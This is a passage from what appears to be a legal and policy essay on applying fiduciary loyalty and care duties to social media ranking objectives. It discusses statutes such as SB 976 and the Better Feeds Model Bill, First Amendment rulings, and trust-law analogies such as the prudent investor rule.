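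Users do have interests in common, though, and feeds that suit each user separately can damage those interests. Suppose our platform has 100 users. Each gains 1 unit of welfare from an outrage-filled feed, but every such feed reduces every user's welfare by 0.02 by making people slightly nastier to one another. If only one user gives up outrage, that user loses 1 and gains 0.02, but if all 100 give it up, each loses 1 and gains 2. A court that examined one feed at a time would find each feed loyal and miss the harm.

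The model statute adopts the collective view, because its test counts collective as well as individual risk. Richards and colleagues' examples of collective risk include corrosion of public discourse and barriers to civic participation. They want privacy law to become less individualistic, partly because systemic harms are hard to measure one person at a time. But a company still owes the duty only to people who have entrusted something to it. Someone who has never opened an account has no claim under the duty, even if they suffer from a nastier public life.

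As a no-conflict rule, the statute could prohibit a high comment weight that earns the company a great deal while setting users against one another, but it would not require the company to adopt a bridging score. To use it against the comment weight, a plaintiff would need to show that the collective harm was real and large enough. The effects measured so far are small. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because writers and politicians would adapt to the new incentives. Experiments on individual users do not capture that adaptation.

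### Viewpoint control

The obvious objection is that whoever defines users' collective interests could use them to justify controlling opinion. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use their method to force values on people. A government could replace "anti-democratic" with "unpatriotic" in the instructions without changing the rest of the system. Apart from free-speech limits on what a state may order, a loyalty duty that allowed this would have little to do with users' interests.

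Even well-meant definitions of a value can favor some political views over others. Under Jia's coding rules, an emotional post about politics gets a 2 for partisan animosity even if it insults nobody, so a furious account of a real injustice moves down the feed. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation also counts against a post, but a voter may sincerely believe that the other party's bill deserves no cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans, which is some reassurance about party bias, but less about bias against views that neither party represents.

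Users may not notice which values a ranking favors. In Jia's first experiment, hiding posts behind warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, but moving or removing the same posts did not. About three quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect on their experience. Because people cannot object to a value they don't know about, these results are a reason to require disclosure under a duty based on trust, though a company might take them as proof that quiet demotion is harmless.

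Supporters reply that every ranking score already embodies values. Jia and colleagues argue that today's feeds encode a position on democratic attitudes whether or not anyone intended it, and that naming a value at least lets people see and adjust it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that personal values such as pleasure and novelty appeared more than twice as strongly in participants' ordinary X feeds as social values such as caring. When users set the sliders, the order of the resulting feed was almost uncorrelated with X's.

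These figures describe finished feeds, so they reflect both what people post and what the algorithm picks. The reply still refutes the idea that engagement ranking is neutral and any other ranking is an imposition, but it doesn't settle who should choose the values. An engagement score at least depends on what millions of people do, whereas a named value can be chosen in a single meeting. That is a reason to let users choose wherever a feed can differ from person to person, and to keep company-chosen values for harms that users can only avoid together.

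### When users want different things

A duty to users as a group requires combining their interests. Personalization removes much of the difficulty, because a cooking enthusiast and a football fan can have different feeds. But they still share the weight that the ranking gives to comments, the default settings, and the incentives that the feed creates for people who post.

Social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into one decision, gives little help in ranking by the interests of users as a group. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every rule for picking one winner from ranked ballots either lets one voter decide, limits the result to two options or sometimes rewards insincere voting. Suppose 100 users vote for a default feed, and 40 want news first, 35 want entertainment and 25 want friends' posts. If everyone votes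 sincerely, news wins. But if the 25 prefer entertainment to news, they can vote for entertainment instead, which then wins with 60 votes.

A platform that infers interests from behaviour faces the same problem as an election if users learn that exaggerating their reactions changes the result. This is another reason for Benthall and Shekman's advice against continuous learning, because a platform that assesses people's interests first and combines them later is harder to manipulate. They also mention approval voting, in which people accept or reject each option without ranking them, as less prone to manipulation.

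Other impossibility results concern the objective itself. In population ethics, no complete ranking of outcomes for a group satisfies all the moral intuitions that people want it to respect. One way out is to accept an incomplete ranking, which calls one feed better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose our platform has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are vulnerable to eating disorders, and is choosing how many diet videos to recommend:

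| Feed | Benefit to each of 950 users | Benefit to each of 50 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many diet videos | 6 | −10 | 5,200 |
| Few | 5 | 2 | 4,850 |
| None | 3 | 2 | 2,950 |

The incomplete ranking rules out the feed with no diet videos, because the feed with few is better for most users and equally good for the rest. It does not rank the feed with many against the feed with few. Maximizing the total would mean showing the feed with many, which would badly harm 50 people.

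A duty to users as a group can work even when their interests conflict. Trustees manage property for children and widows with competing interests, and courts enforce the trustees' duties without a perfect formula for balancing those interests. But the method a company uses to combine its users' interests is a moral choice, so the company should have to explain it and cannot present its aggregate objective as simply what its users want.

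### Impartiality and the most vulnerable

Trust law handles such conflicts through the duty of impartiality, which lets trustees treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. Benthall and Shekman add that the purpose of the relationship should guide the balance. Company directors may similarly give different classes of shareholders more or less weight as circumstances change.

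Under this standard, our platform could defend either "many" or "few". It would breach the duty if it chose "many" because diet advertisers pay well. But a popular feed usually earns more, so a company can nearly always describe a profitable choice as concern for the majority. A court would have to look at how the company made the decision and whether it had ever accepted lower revenue to protect a smaller group.

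Richards and colleagues propose a firmer rule. When the interests of different groups of users conflict, the company should give priority to the most vulnerable group. It would identify that group by examining how the practice's effects differ by race, religion, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. If no group is disproportionately vulnerable, the company should avoid preferential treatment. The rule appears in the proposed legislative findings, not in the statute itself, so it would guide courts without directly binding companies.

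The rule favours "few" over "many", which seems right. Taken literally, though, it would also let a trivial gain for the 50 outweigh any loss to the 950. A milder reading gives vulnerable users extra weight. In this example, the 950 lose 950 units in total and the 50 gain 600, so "few" wins once each vulnerable user counts for more than about 1.6 ordinary users. Legislators could choose such a weight, but they would have to defend it, and the findings don't include one.

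Personalization could do better still by showing few diet videos to the 50 and many to everyone else, for a total of 5,800. But the platform would have to identify users with eating disorders, and a loyal company should hesitate to compile that list. Asking users whether they want fewer such videos is less intrusive, although it misses those who don't recognize that they have a problem.

Sometimes the conflict is within the vulnerable group. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that members of minorities who quote racist abuse directed at them report that platforms mistake their posts for hate speech. A filter that hides slurs from some members of a minority can therefore silence others who are trying to expose the abuse. A company that gives priority to that minority must still decide which of its members to favour.

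## Laws and proposals that already regulate ranking objectives

Lawmakers have written many rules about feeds, but few mention what a feed should maximize. In its *Better Feeds* report, the Knight-Georgetown Institute counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 American states in 2023 and 2024, more than a dozen of which became law. Many attempts at regulation restrict personalization, or algorithms altogether. Such restrictions are easier to draft than a duty to rank well, but they can forbid good rankings along with bad ones.

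### Loyalty by name

Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018 and again in later Congresses. Its duty of loyalty would forbid an online service to use people's identifying data in a way that benefits the company to the user's detriment. But the ban would apply only if the use also either causes foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or is unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. That condition would protect most feeds. Our user's regretted evening with the outrage clip benefits the company to his detriment, but it costs him no money, and few people are surprised to find outrage on a feed. Under the scholars' model statute, the evening would at least count as a loss.

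The 2019 version of the New York Privacy Act, which did not pass, went much further. It would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to the companies' own interests. This duty would have overridden any duty to shareholders, which would have settled by statute Khan and Pozen's dispute with Tuch about divided loyalties. Applied to a feed, the duty comes close to the user-maximizing rule, and a company would have struggled to justify any advertisement that made the feed worse.

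The first title of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was called "Duty of Loyalty", but it contained no general duty of loyalty. It contained rules on collecting less data, handling sensitive data, designing for privacy and not charging people more for using their rights. None of these rules would have changed the weight a recommender gives to comments.

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 regulates data intermediaries, which are services that connect people with organizations that want their data. When an intermediary helps people exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest, chiefly by informing and advising them before they consent. This duty does not apply to social media feeds, which are a different kind of service.

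California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, also from 2022, came closer to the no-conflict idea and states it almost exactly. It declares that companies should put children's privacy, safety and well-being ahead of commercial interests when the two conflict, though this appears in the law's declarations and not its operative duties. A court blocked the whole code, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court overturned large parts of that injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026).

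### Feeds built from a minor's data

California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. Federal judge Edward Davila explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) that a feed counts as addictive under the Act if it relies even partly on data linked to a person or their device, whether or not that person supplied the data, to recommend, select or prioritize users' posts. The definition applies whether or not anyone becomes addicted.

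Several exceptions let a platform answer a search that it does not link to the user, follow privacy and accessibility settings, and deliver direct messages. A platform may also show media that the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, including everything by a chosen creator. The same exception covers requests to block media or rank it higher or lower.

Suppose our user is 15 and his parents have not consented. The table applies the definition to several ways of ordering his feed.

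| How the platform orders the feed | Likely result under SB 976 |
|---|---|
| Predicted watching and commenting, based on his history | Forbidden |
| Predicted "worth the time" answers, based on his history | Forbidden |
| Newest posts from accounts he follows | Allowed |
| The same posts, reordered by his predicted interest | Forbidden |
| Clips with the most comments from all users | Allowed |

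The law therefore restricts the ranking score's inputs but not its objective. A platform could calculate average watching and commenting rates across all its users, apply the same weights as before, and put the outrage clip at the top of every teenager's feed. But it could not use a proxy model to put the cooking lesson first for a teenager who would value it, because the model requires his data.

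This makes more sense if the aim is to reduce compulsive use. A non-personalized feed is probably less absorbing, because people spent much less time on the chronological feeds that companies tested. But a feed that is easy to leave can still serve users poorly, and the *Better Feeds* report objects that blanket limits on personalization overlook many designs that would benefit users.

The exception for express requests follows the obedience model of loyalty, and it covers less than users can ask for in the prompt boxes that platforms now offer. A request for one cook's videos plainly qualifies, but a request for "more cooking" is less certain to, because the exception refers to specific media and creators. New York and other states argued in a brief to Davila that platforms may recommend anything that responds to a user's affirmative conduct, which would help the broader request qualify.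 Even so, a platform loses the exception if it combines the request with other information about the user, as commercial feeds normally do.

Unlike the model loyalty statute, SB 976 allows an otherwise prohibited feed with consent. The consent comes from a parent, who is less exposed to the feed's pull but may know no more about the ranking score than the child does. Companies must also let parents limit a child's time on the personalized feed, with a default of one hour a day. Until the end of 2026, the restrictions apply only to users the company knows are minors. From January 2027, they apply to everyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

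New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also passed in 2024, works much the same way and has a similar exception for media that a user expressly requests. The state published its detailed rules in July 2026. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that they restrict children's access to feeds based on previous likes or engagement. The rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, but parents will be able to permit personalized feeds. In November the trade association NetChoice asked a federal judge to block the rules, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

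California has since added a stricter law, AB 1709, which bans platforms from offering "addictive" features to anyone under 16 starting in January 2027. These features include infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, according to *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). The original bill would have banned social media completely for that age group. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that worked on the amendments, supports the final version because it preserves access. *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (Deeplinks, 2026) argued in July that the amended bill was still a ban in practice. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November.

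An earlier draft would have come closer to regulating the objective. The April version, as summarized in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1709* (2026), counted a feature as addictive if it was "psychologically exploitative", was meant to maximize engagement, and could foreseeably result in compulsive use. A prosecutor would have had to prove what the company was trying to do, most naturally by using its team goals and launch tests as evidence. A feed designed to maximize "worth the time" answers could have fallen outside this definition.

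States can also obtain such changes by suing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims that its products harm children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to make changes similar to those in AB 1709. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but it avoids the constitutional litigation that has delayed the statutes.

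### Europe's options and signals

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests.

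Article 38 lets adults opt out of a profiled feed, while California lets parents veto one for their children. But the platform may keep the profiled feed as the default, and few people change their settings. Someone who does switch gets a feed that can't use his profile to predict what he values, so he loses the cooking lesson's p(worth the time) along with the outrage clip's p(comment).

The European Commission's guidelines on minors, published in July 2025 under Article 28, are more useful for an objective function. They recommend that platforms prioritize explicit signals, such as topics a young person selects, survey answers and negative feedback, over implicit ones, such as clicks and viewing time. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors adequately.

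In the earlier example, the user asked for more cooking and less outrage, and the platform added a "match" term with weight w to its score. Priority should at least mean that the request outweighs predicted behaviour when the two conflict. The cooking lesson ranks above the outrage clip once w exceeds 0.21, but the friend's news does so only once w exceeds 0.36. A regulator could test for the second result, since a user who asks for less outrage presumably wants it ranked below posts he has not complained about. The Commission gives no threshold for w, so a platform could defend a much smaller weight.

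The Commission also consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative and addictive design across consumer services. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) recommends a standard based on long-term user value, meaning what users would want on reflection, rather than on particular features alone.

### A bill that names an objective

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (November 2025) would require platforms to configure every recommender that uses personal data to "maximize one or more long-term user value metrics" by default. The bill defines long-term user value as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", as expressed to the platform through "high-value data".

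The definition of high-value data determines which of the translations in earlier sections would count. It includes survey answers, predictions based on them, settings, search queries, written prompts and explicit ratings. It excludes engagement, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover likes, dislikes, comments and watching. A proxy model trained on "worth the time" answers would therefore qualify as a metric, even though it uses clicks as inputs. Retention would not, because a return visit is not a preference the user has expressed. Preferences inferred only from behaviour would also fail, whatever method is used to infer them.

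The boundary is unclear in places. A "not interested" click is an explicit instruction, but it is also an indication of disapproval, which the bill classes as engagement. Answers to Meta's question about whether people are likely to return for more posts like the one shown are also survey data. Since the platform chooses its own metrics, it could adopt that question and end up maximizing something close to retention.

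The bill's duty to maximize users' value is the user-maximizing rule, which is much stricter than the no-conflict rule in the scholars' model statute. If our platform chose p(worth the time) as its only metric, it would have to rank the clips B, C, A. Adding that prediction to the old score with a weight of 0.5 would leave the outrage clip on top and breach the bill. With two metrics, the duty becomes indeterminate, because a feed that maximizes what users learn may not maximize how satisfied they are, and the bill has no rule for weighing one against the other.

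Read literally, the bill also covers advertising, because its definition of an item includes advertisements. A system that uses personal data to choose ads would have to rank them by their value to the user rather than by what the advertiser pays. The drafters may not have intended this, and it would replace much of the platforms' business model. A legislature that does not want that result should exclude ads from the default rule and regulate them separately.

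The model bill goes beyond the Knight-Georgetown Institute's earlier advice for the United States. The institute's March 2025 report proposed making a recommender built for long-term value the default only for American minors. If a platform knew too little about what a minor valued, it would show a non-personalized feed instead. Adults would have had a choice of recommenders, including at least one built for long-term value. Outside the United States, the report recommended the long-term-value default for all users. The model bill applies that default to everyone and drops the non-personalized fallback for minors.

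The bill would still require platforms to give users simple controls for choosing what to recommend or block, and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with their instructions. It therefore combines the two models of loyalty, with obedience for users who give instructions and something like best interests for the rest. It defines even those best interests by what users have told the company, which limits the scope for paternalism.

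The *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, is almost identical to the model and would take effect in January 2027. It omits the model's most alarming provision for companies, damages of at least $5,000 per user for each violation. Under that provision, a platform with a million users in one state could owe $5 billion for a single misconfigured default. Companies would take a penalty of that size seriously, but it fits badly with a duty whose main terms nobody has yet interpreted.

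Such a bill would also conflict with California's SB 976, under which a 15-year-old's feed cannot use the personal data needed to optimise for long-term value unless a parent consents. The model bill resolves conflicts in favour of whichever law protects consumers most, but which law that is depends on whether a teenager is safer with a non-personalised feed or with one trained on his considered answers.

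### Publishing weights, goals and experiments

Legislators can require disclosure without deciding what a good feed is. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires large social media platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and how those assessments affect ranking. Platforms must also describe their experiments on large groups of users. They can still rank as they like, but a plaintiff could later compare their explanations with their conduct.

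The model bill would require platforms to list each recommender's inputs and sort its weights into quartiles by importance to the result. This protects trade secrets, but it conceals most of the information a loyalty case would depend on. For example, when X cut its reply weight by more than half, this disclosure would have shown no change if the weight stayed in the top quartile.

"Importance" also needs a definition. In our platform's score, watching adds more points than commenting to all three clips (0.60 against 0.40 for the outrage clip, and 0.50 against 0.08 for the cooking lesson), so by that measure it is the more important term. But the comment term varies more from clip to clip, by 0.32 points against 0.20, and is the only reason the friend's news ranks above the cooking lesson. A platform could truthfully rank either term first. The bill leaves such details to the attorney general,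 who should probably ask how much the order of the feed changes when a term is removed.

A more original requirement is that companies publish each year the objectives and performance metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders. This would show whether engineers have a reason to weaken a "worth the time" term, which cannot be seen from the ranking formula. A company also could not satisfy the requirement by adding a token term to its score.

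The bill would also require holdouts of at least 12 months for every change to a recommender's design. Each year the company would publish its value metrics for the holdout and for everyone else, and pay for an independent audit. This would catch effects that slowly reverse, as happened with clickbait at Facebook. The attorney general could exempt changes that prevent immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue, so that a company need not leave a control group exposed to a known danger.

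The annual comparison could still hide a harmful change among good ones. If one new feature raised the share of clips that users find worthwhile by 3 percentage points and another lowered it by 2, the published figures would show a gain of 1 point. Separate holdouts would expose the loss, but the bill requires only "at least one" group. The bill also sets no minimum result, but a company whose users did worse than the holdout would have to publish that result, and a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the default was not maximizing value for users.

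### What the First Amendment leaves open

American laws on ranking must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices about other people's speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court applied the same principle to laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate content. Under this principle, a platform that removes or demotes posts according to its own standards is expressing a view about them, and forcing it to carry them interferes with that expression.

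In a footnote, the Court set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Barrett, in her concurrence, also raised doubt about feeds that automatically show whatever the algorithm predicts a user will like. These descriptions fit engagement ranking fairly well, although real feeds also apply content rules.

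The dispute over SB 976 has tested this gap. NetChoice challenged the law on its face, asking the courts to block it for everybody, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, that NetChoice fell far short of showing this. It had not even established which services the law covered, and the court questioned whether it applied to ESPN, Airbnb and a chess site.

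Nelson described a spectrum from algorithms that carry out human editorial directions and promote the platform's own message, which are likely to be protected speech, to algorithms that only reflect users' revealed preferences, which probably are not. Where a feed falls depends on how it works, so the court held that the companies themselves had to take part in the case. It made no final decision about any of their feeds.

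The court did block one default setting, which hid like counts from minors. Like counts are speech, and the rule singled them out by content, so it faced strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. The rule failed that test because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. A rule making minors' accounts private by default survived because it applied regardless of what the posts were about and so faced a more lenient test.

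Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and submitted evidence about their own systems. In August 2026 Davila refused to block the feed provisions. He distinguished content moderation, where people decide that nudity or hate speech is bad, from personalization, where a model predicts what each user will find interesting. He reasoned that a company showing someone cat videos is not expressing an opinion about cats, and wrote that the personalized feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

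The companies replied that people had built these systems and chosen their goals. Davila was not persuaded that choosing to maximize engagement expresses anything. He also rejected the argument that the law violates minors' right to receive information, because they can still search for any post. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The efficiency point has some force, since a search box is little help to someone who does not yet know what to look for.

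The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. Later in August, he refused to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California defended the provisions before the Ninth Circuit in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, sees the decision as a template for other states, but they would be wise to wait for the appeal before copying it.

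### Would a loyal feed be speech?

SB 976 limits the data a ranking model can use. A loyalty law that named an objective would instead tell the company what to rank for, and no court in this litigation has ruled on that kind of requirement. Davila's reasoning gives such a law some support. YouTube told him that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", and he treated its feed as a mirror, like the others. If a prediction of satisfaction is not expressive, a prediction of "worth the time" answers probably isn't either.

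Objectives that name specific values are more open to constitutional challenge. If a law required platforms to demote partisan hostility, the state would be deciding which messages deserve less attention, and the law would probably face strict scrutiny. Bridging is harder to classify. Its formula considers only who approves of a post, but if a legislature adopted it to make politics less divisive, challengers would cite that motive in court. A survey-based objective is easier to defend as neutral because users supply the judgements, though the state would still choose the question.

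Courts can also block disclosure requirements. Davila had earlier blocked a part of SB 976 that required companies to publish how many minors used their services, and California did not appeal. A duty to publish ranking weights would compel a different kind of statement, which the state could justify differently, but companies would certainly challenge it.

The mirror metaphor also describes a ranking score imperfectly. Our platform can reorder the feed by changing its comment weight, even if the user and his history stay the same. The company makes that choice, so it cannot attribute the whole order of the feed to its users. The choice is not necessarily speech, however, because a business can make many deliberate decisions about a product without expressing an opinion.

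To win under the First Amendment, platforms stress their own judgement in deciding what people see, but if they faced a loyalty claim, they would prefer to say that the feed gives people what they choose. A court could accept each argument in part, since a feed combines predictions about users with weights set by the company. However, the more successfully a platform claims the weights as its own editorial judgement, the harder it becomes to blame the user for clip A.

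## What a loyalty standard could require of an objective function

If a platform defends its ranking weights as editorial judgement, a court hearing a loyalty claim would have to decide whose interests that judgement served, without knowing exactly how good any feed is for any user. Trust law has faced a similar difficulty since at least 1830, because nobody knows in advance which investments will serve a beneficiary best.

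### How trust law handles an interest nobody can measure

The *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (1997) in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which follows a model law for all states, requires a trustee to use "reasonable care, skill, and caution", judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. The trustee does not have to achieve the best return, and a court judges the decision by what the trustee knew at the time.

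The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints the drafters' official comments on the model law. Courts compare professional trustees with other professionals and amateurs with other amateurs. "Trustees are not insurers", the drafters write, so a sensible decision that loses money is not a breach. But trustees must investigate. In *Estate of Collins*, a 1977 California case, the court held trustees liable for losses because they had lent money against undeveloped land without an appraisal and relied on an unaudited financial statement. Trustees must also monitor their investments and, within a reasonable time, sell any that become unsuitable.

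Much of this would apply to a feed. A court could ask whether a competent platform of the same size would have checked how its score affected users, and how it would have responded to the results. The court would judge the feed as a whole, since one bad clip proves as little as one bad share in a portfolio. The main difference is that a trustee's results are measured in dollars, whereas a platform has to choose its measure of success before anyone can review its performance.

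The drafters also abolished rules against particular kinds of investment. Some states had kept lists of approved investments, which became outdated. Trustees once considered shares too risky and long-term bonds ideal, until they discovered how much inflation could hurt bonds. But the drafters kept the ban on self-dealing. A trustee may now invest in a second mortgage, but not in one on property that the trustee owns. A court could similarly accept predicted comments as a term in a ranking score, unless the company uses that term to benefit itself at users' expense.

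### A robo-adviser with too much cash

The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes a case that resembles a dispute over a ranking weight. Schwab ran a robo-adviser, software that chooses a client's mix of investments, and kept part of each portfolio in cash. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports a cash share of between 6% and 29.4%.

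Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But its own analyses showed that under most market conditions, holding this cash would make clients less money for the same risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

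Like our platform's comment weight, the cash share was a setting in an automated system that affected both the customer's results and the company's income. But the SEC charged Schwab with misleading clients about the cash, and Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case therefore does not establish that the same allocation would have been unlawful if clients had known about it.

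Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties (Federal Register, 2019), disclosure and informed consent can keep a conflict of interest from being a breach of fiduciary duty in itself, but they do not satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. An adviser that has a conflict cannot say only that it "may" have one. If the conflict is too complicated to explain to ordinary clients, the adviser has to eliminate it or reduce it until they can understand it. A score that adds up fifteen predictions is probably too complicated to explain to most users.

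In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) also doubt that disclosure is enough, because companies tend to bury notices in the terms of use or show so many that people dismiss them. The paper proposes that designers of AI assistants remove clear conflicts of interest, flag any that remain, and make the system's goals visible to users or auditors.

The SEC tried not to make loyalty too demanding. Its draft would have required advisers to put the client's interest "first", but after an industry group objected, the SEC changed the wording to say that advisers must not "subordinate" clients' interests to their own. An adviser may recommend an expensive fund that suits the client, and recommending whatever pays the adviser least does not prove that the advice is good. By the same reasoning, a profitable feed can be loyal, and a platform would not prove its loyalty just by giving up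 revenue.

### Six demands and five tests

The table lists six requirements a loyalty standard could place on a platform, from least to most ambitious. Loyalty here means a no-conflict rule, or a duty not to betray.

| Demand | Does it follow from a duty not to betray? | Can a regulator measure compliance? | Can the company still serve itself? | Does it cope with differences among users? | Would it survive constitutional review? |
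|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove terms that favour the platform at users' expense | Yes | Easily for a paid bonus, less so for comments | Yes | Partly, if tests cover separate groups | Probably |
| Stop using a proxy once the company's own data show that it harms users | Yes | Yes, if the data exist | Yes, with a different proxy | Yes, if harm to one group is enough | Probably, if users' answers define the harm |
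| Honour express preferences | Mostly | Yes, with paired test accounts | Yes | Only for users who express them | Probably, because users make the choice |
| Collect and record evidence of users' interests | Indirectly, through care | Yes | Yes, at some cost | Depends on who answers | Probably, if the records stay private |
| Run and publish holdouts | Indirectly, through care | Yes | Yes | Only with large groups | Uncertain for publication |
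| Maximize a named measure of well-being | No | No | Barely | Poorly | Uncertain |

Self-serving terms are easiest to identify when they have no other purpose, as with the bonus for a paying partner. An auditor can rank the same clips with and without the bonus and compare how users judge the results. According to the Federal Register, the SEC has brought numerous cases against advisers who put profitable trades in their own accounts and worse ones in their clients'. A bonus that regularly displaces better clips is similar. The weight on comments is harder to judge because comments also help some users find what they like. A regulator would need an experiment to show whether a particular weight does more harm than good.

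A company that keeps using a proxy after learning that it harms users has put its own interest first. A rule against this needs a standard of proof. Suppose a platform runs 200 experiments a year on changes that have no real effect, and tests each at the usual 5% level. About five will look harmful by chance, and another five will look beneficial. If the platform repeats the five that looked harmful, on average only about 0.1 of them will look harmful again. A sensible rule would therefore require the platform to repeat the test promptly and change the score if the result holds.

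According to the comments reprinted by the Maine Legislature, an older statement of trust law treated a year as ordinarily a reasonable time for selling an unsuitable investment, but the 1992 version dropped this rule of thumb. A year would be far too long for correcting a ranking weight, which engineers can change in a day.

This demand works only alongside a duty to collect evidence, since a company that never surveys its users won't learn that it has to stop. That duty resembles a trustee's duty to verify facts and an investment adviser's duty to monitor, which the SEC considers relatively extensive when the adviser has an ongoing relationship with a client and charges a regular fee. People who open an app every day also have an ongoing relationship with it, although the company makes money from their attention instead of a fee.

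The model statute drafted by Richards and colleagues lets companies collect only the data that is strictly necessary for a requested service or a "legitimate interest", which it defines as a lawful objective that doesn't conflict with users' best interests. Such research into whether a feed harms people should qualify as a legitimate interest, provided that the company does not reuse the answers to sell advertising.

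A user's express preferences give a court clearer evidence than surveys do. If a user asks for less outrage and the company ignores the request because it would reduce revenue, the company has betrayed that user. But the no-conflict rule does not necessarily require the company to offer a control for making such requests, so the model statute adds that requirement. Aguirre and colleagues would go further and let users adjust a system's goals, but they would also derive its values from revealed preferences where possible. On a feed, that could bring back the clicks the user was trying to override.

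A company could comply with a duty to run holdouts by using a group too small to reveal anything. The rule should therefore make the company state in advance the smallest change it could detect. Publishing the results would help outsiders, but a confidential report to a regulator would provide much of the same benefit with less constitutional risk.

Maximizing well-being goes well beyond a duty not to betray, and no regulator could verify it. Ranking changes usually affect well-being too little for a survey to detect, so a company that tried hard to maximize it might look the same as one that ignored it. A named measure could be more useful as a safe harbour. Benthall and Shekman suggest a law could define a floor above which a company counts as compliant. For example, a platform could receive that protection if its holdout ruled out a meaningful loss on an approved measure and its own records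 contained no evidence of other harm.

### The prudent user rule

Benthall and Shekman invent a social media company called Zmeta to illustrate how a court might judge engagement ranking. The company goes on trial after its service turns out to be addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that it acted in good faith because engagement is a sign of users' interest. The court could apply the prudent user rule, informed by research on addiction and well-being, and find the company negligent.

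On the facts they give, they are right to call this a breach of care. Good faith may be a defense against a claim of disloyalty, but it does not excuse a company for neglecting the research. If Zmeta had discovered the harm in its own surveys and kept the score because the alternative reduced advertising, it would have breached its duty of loyalty too. The two duties also overlap in trust law, because a trustee who sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests is not managing their money prudently.

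The distinction between carelessness and disloyalty can affect what a plaintiff recovers. Carelessness traditionally leads to compensation for the plaintiff's loss, which is hard to calculate for a wasted evening, whereas a disloyal fiduciary may have to give up its profits. The model statute makes the distinction less important, because its test compares benefits and risks regardless of motive and it allows restitution for any breach of its loyalty provisions.

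As Benthall and Shekman describe it, the prudent user rule is too blunt because it treats engagement as a bad proxy everywhere, much as older trust law treated second mortgages as bad investments. Engagement can be a reasonable guide when content is not very habit-forming and its quality doesn't vary much. A better rule would judge the process behind a decision, as the prudent investor rule does. Ranking by engagement without checking its effects would be negligent, but continuing to do so after good checks found no harm would not.

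What counts as a good check should depend on the company's resources. A small forum could rely on published research, while a platform with thousands of engineers would have to run its own experiments. The model statute exempts businesses with average annual revenue of up to $41 million if they handle the data of no more than 200,000 people and are not data brokers.

A general standard can also override what particular people want. Benthall and Shekman point out that under the prudent investor rule, a trustee might not have to honour one beneficiary's political objection to an investment, because the preference may not be prudent. This reason is weaker for a feed, since a taste for cooking or football is rarely imprudent and the platform already ranks separately for each user. A prudent user rule should therefore set the default, and users' own instructions should override it unless following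 them would cause serious harm.

### What would count as proof

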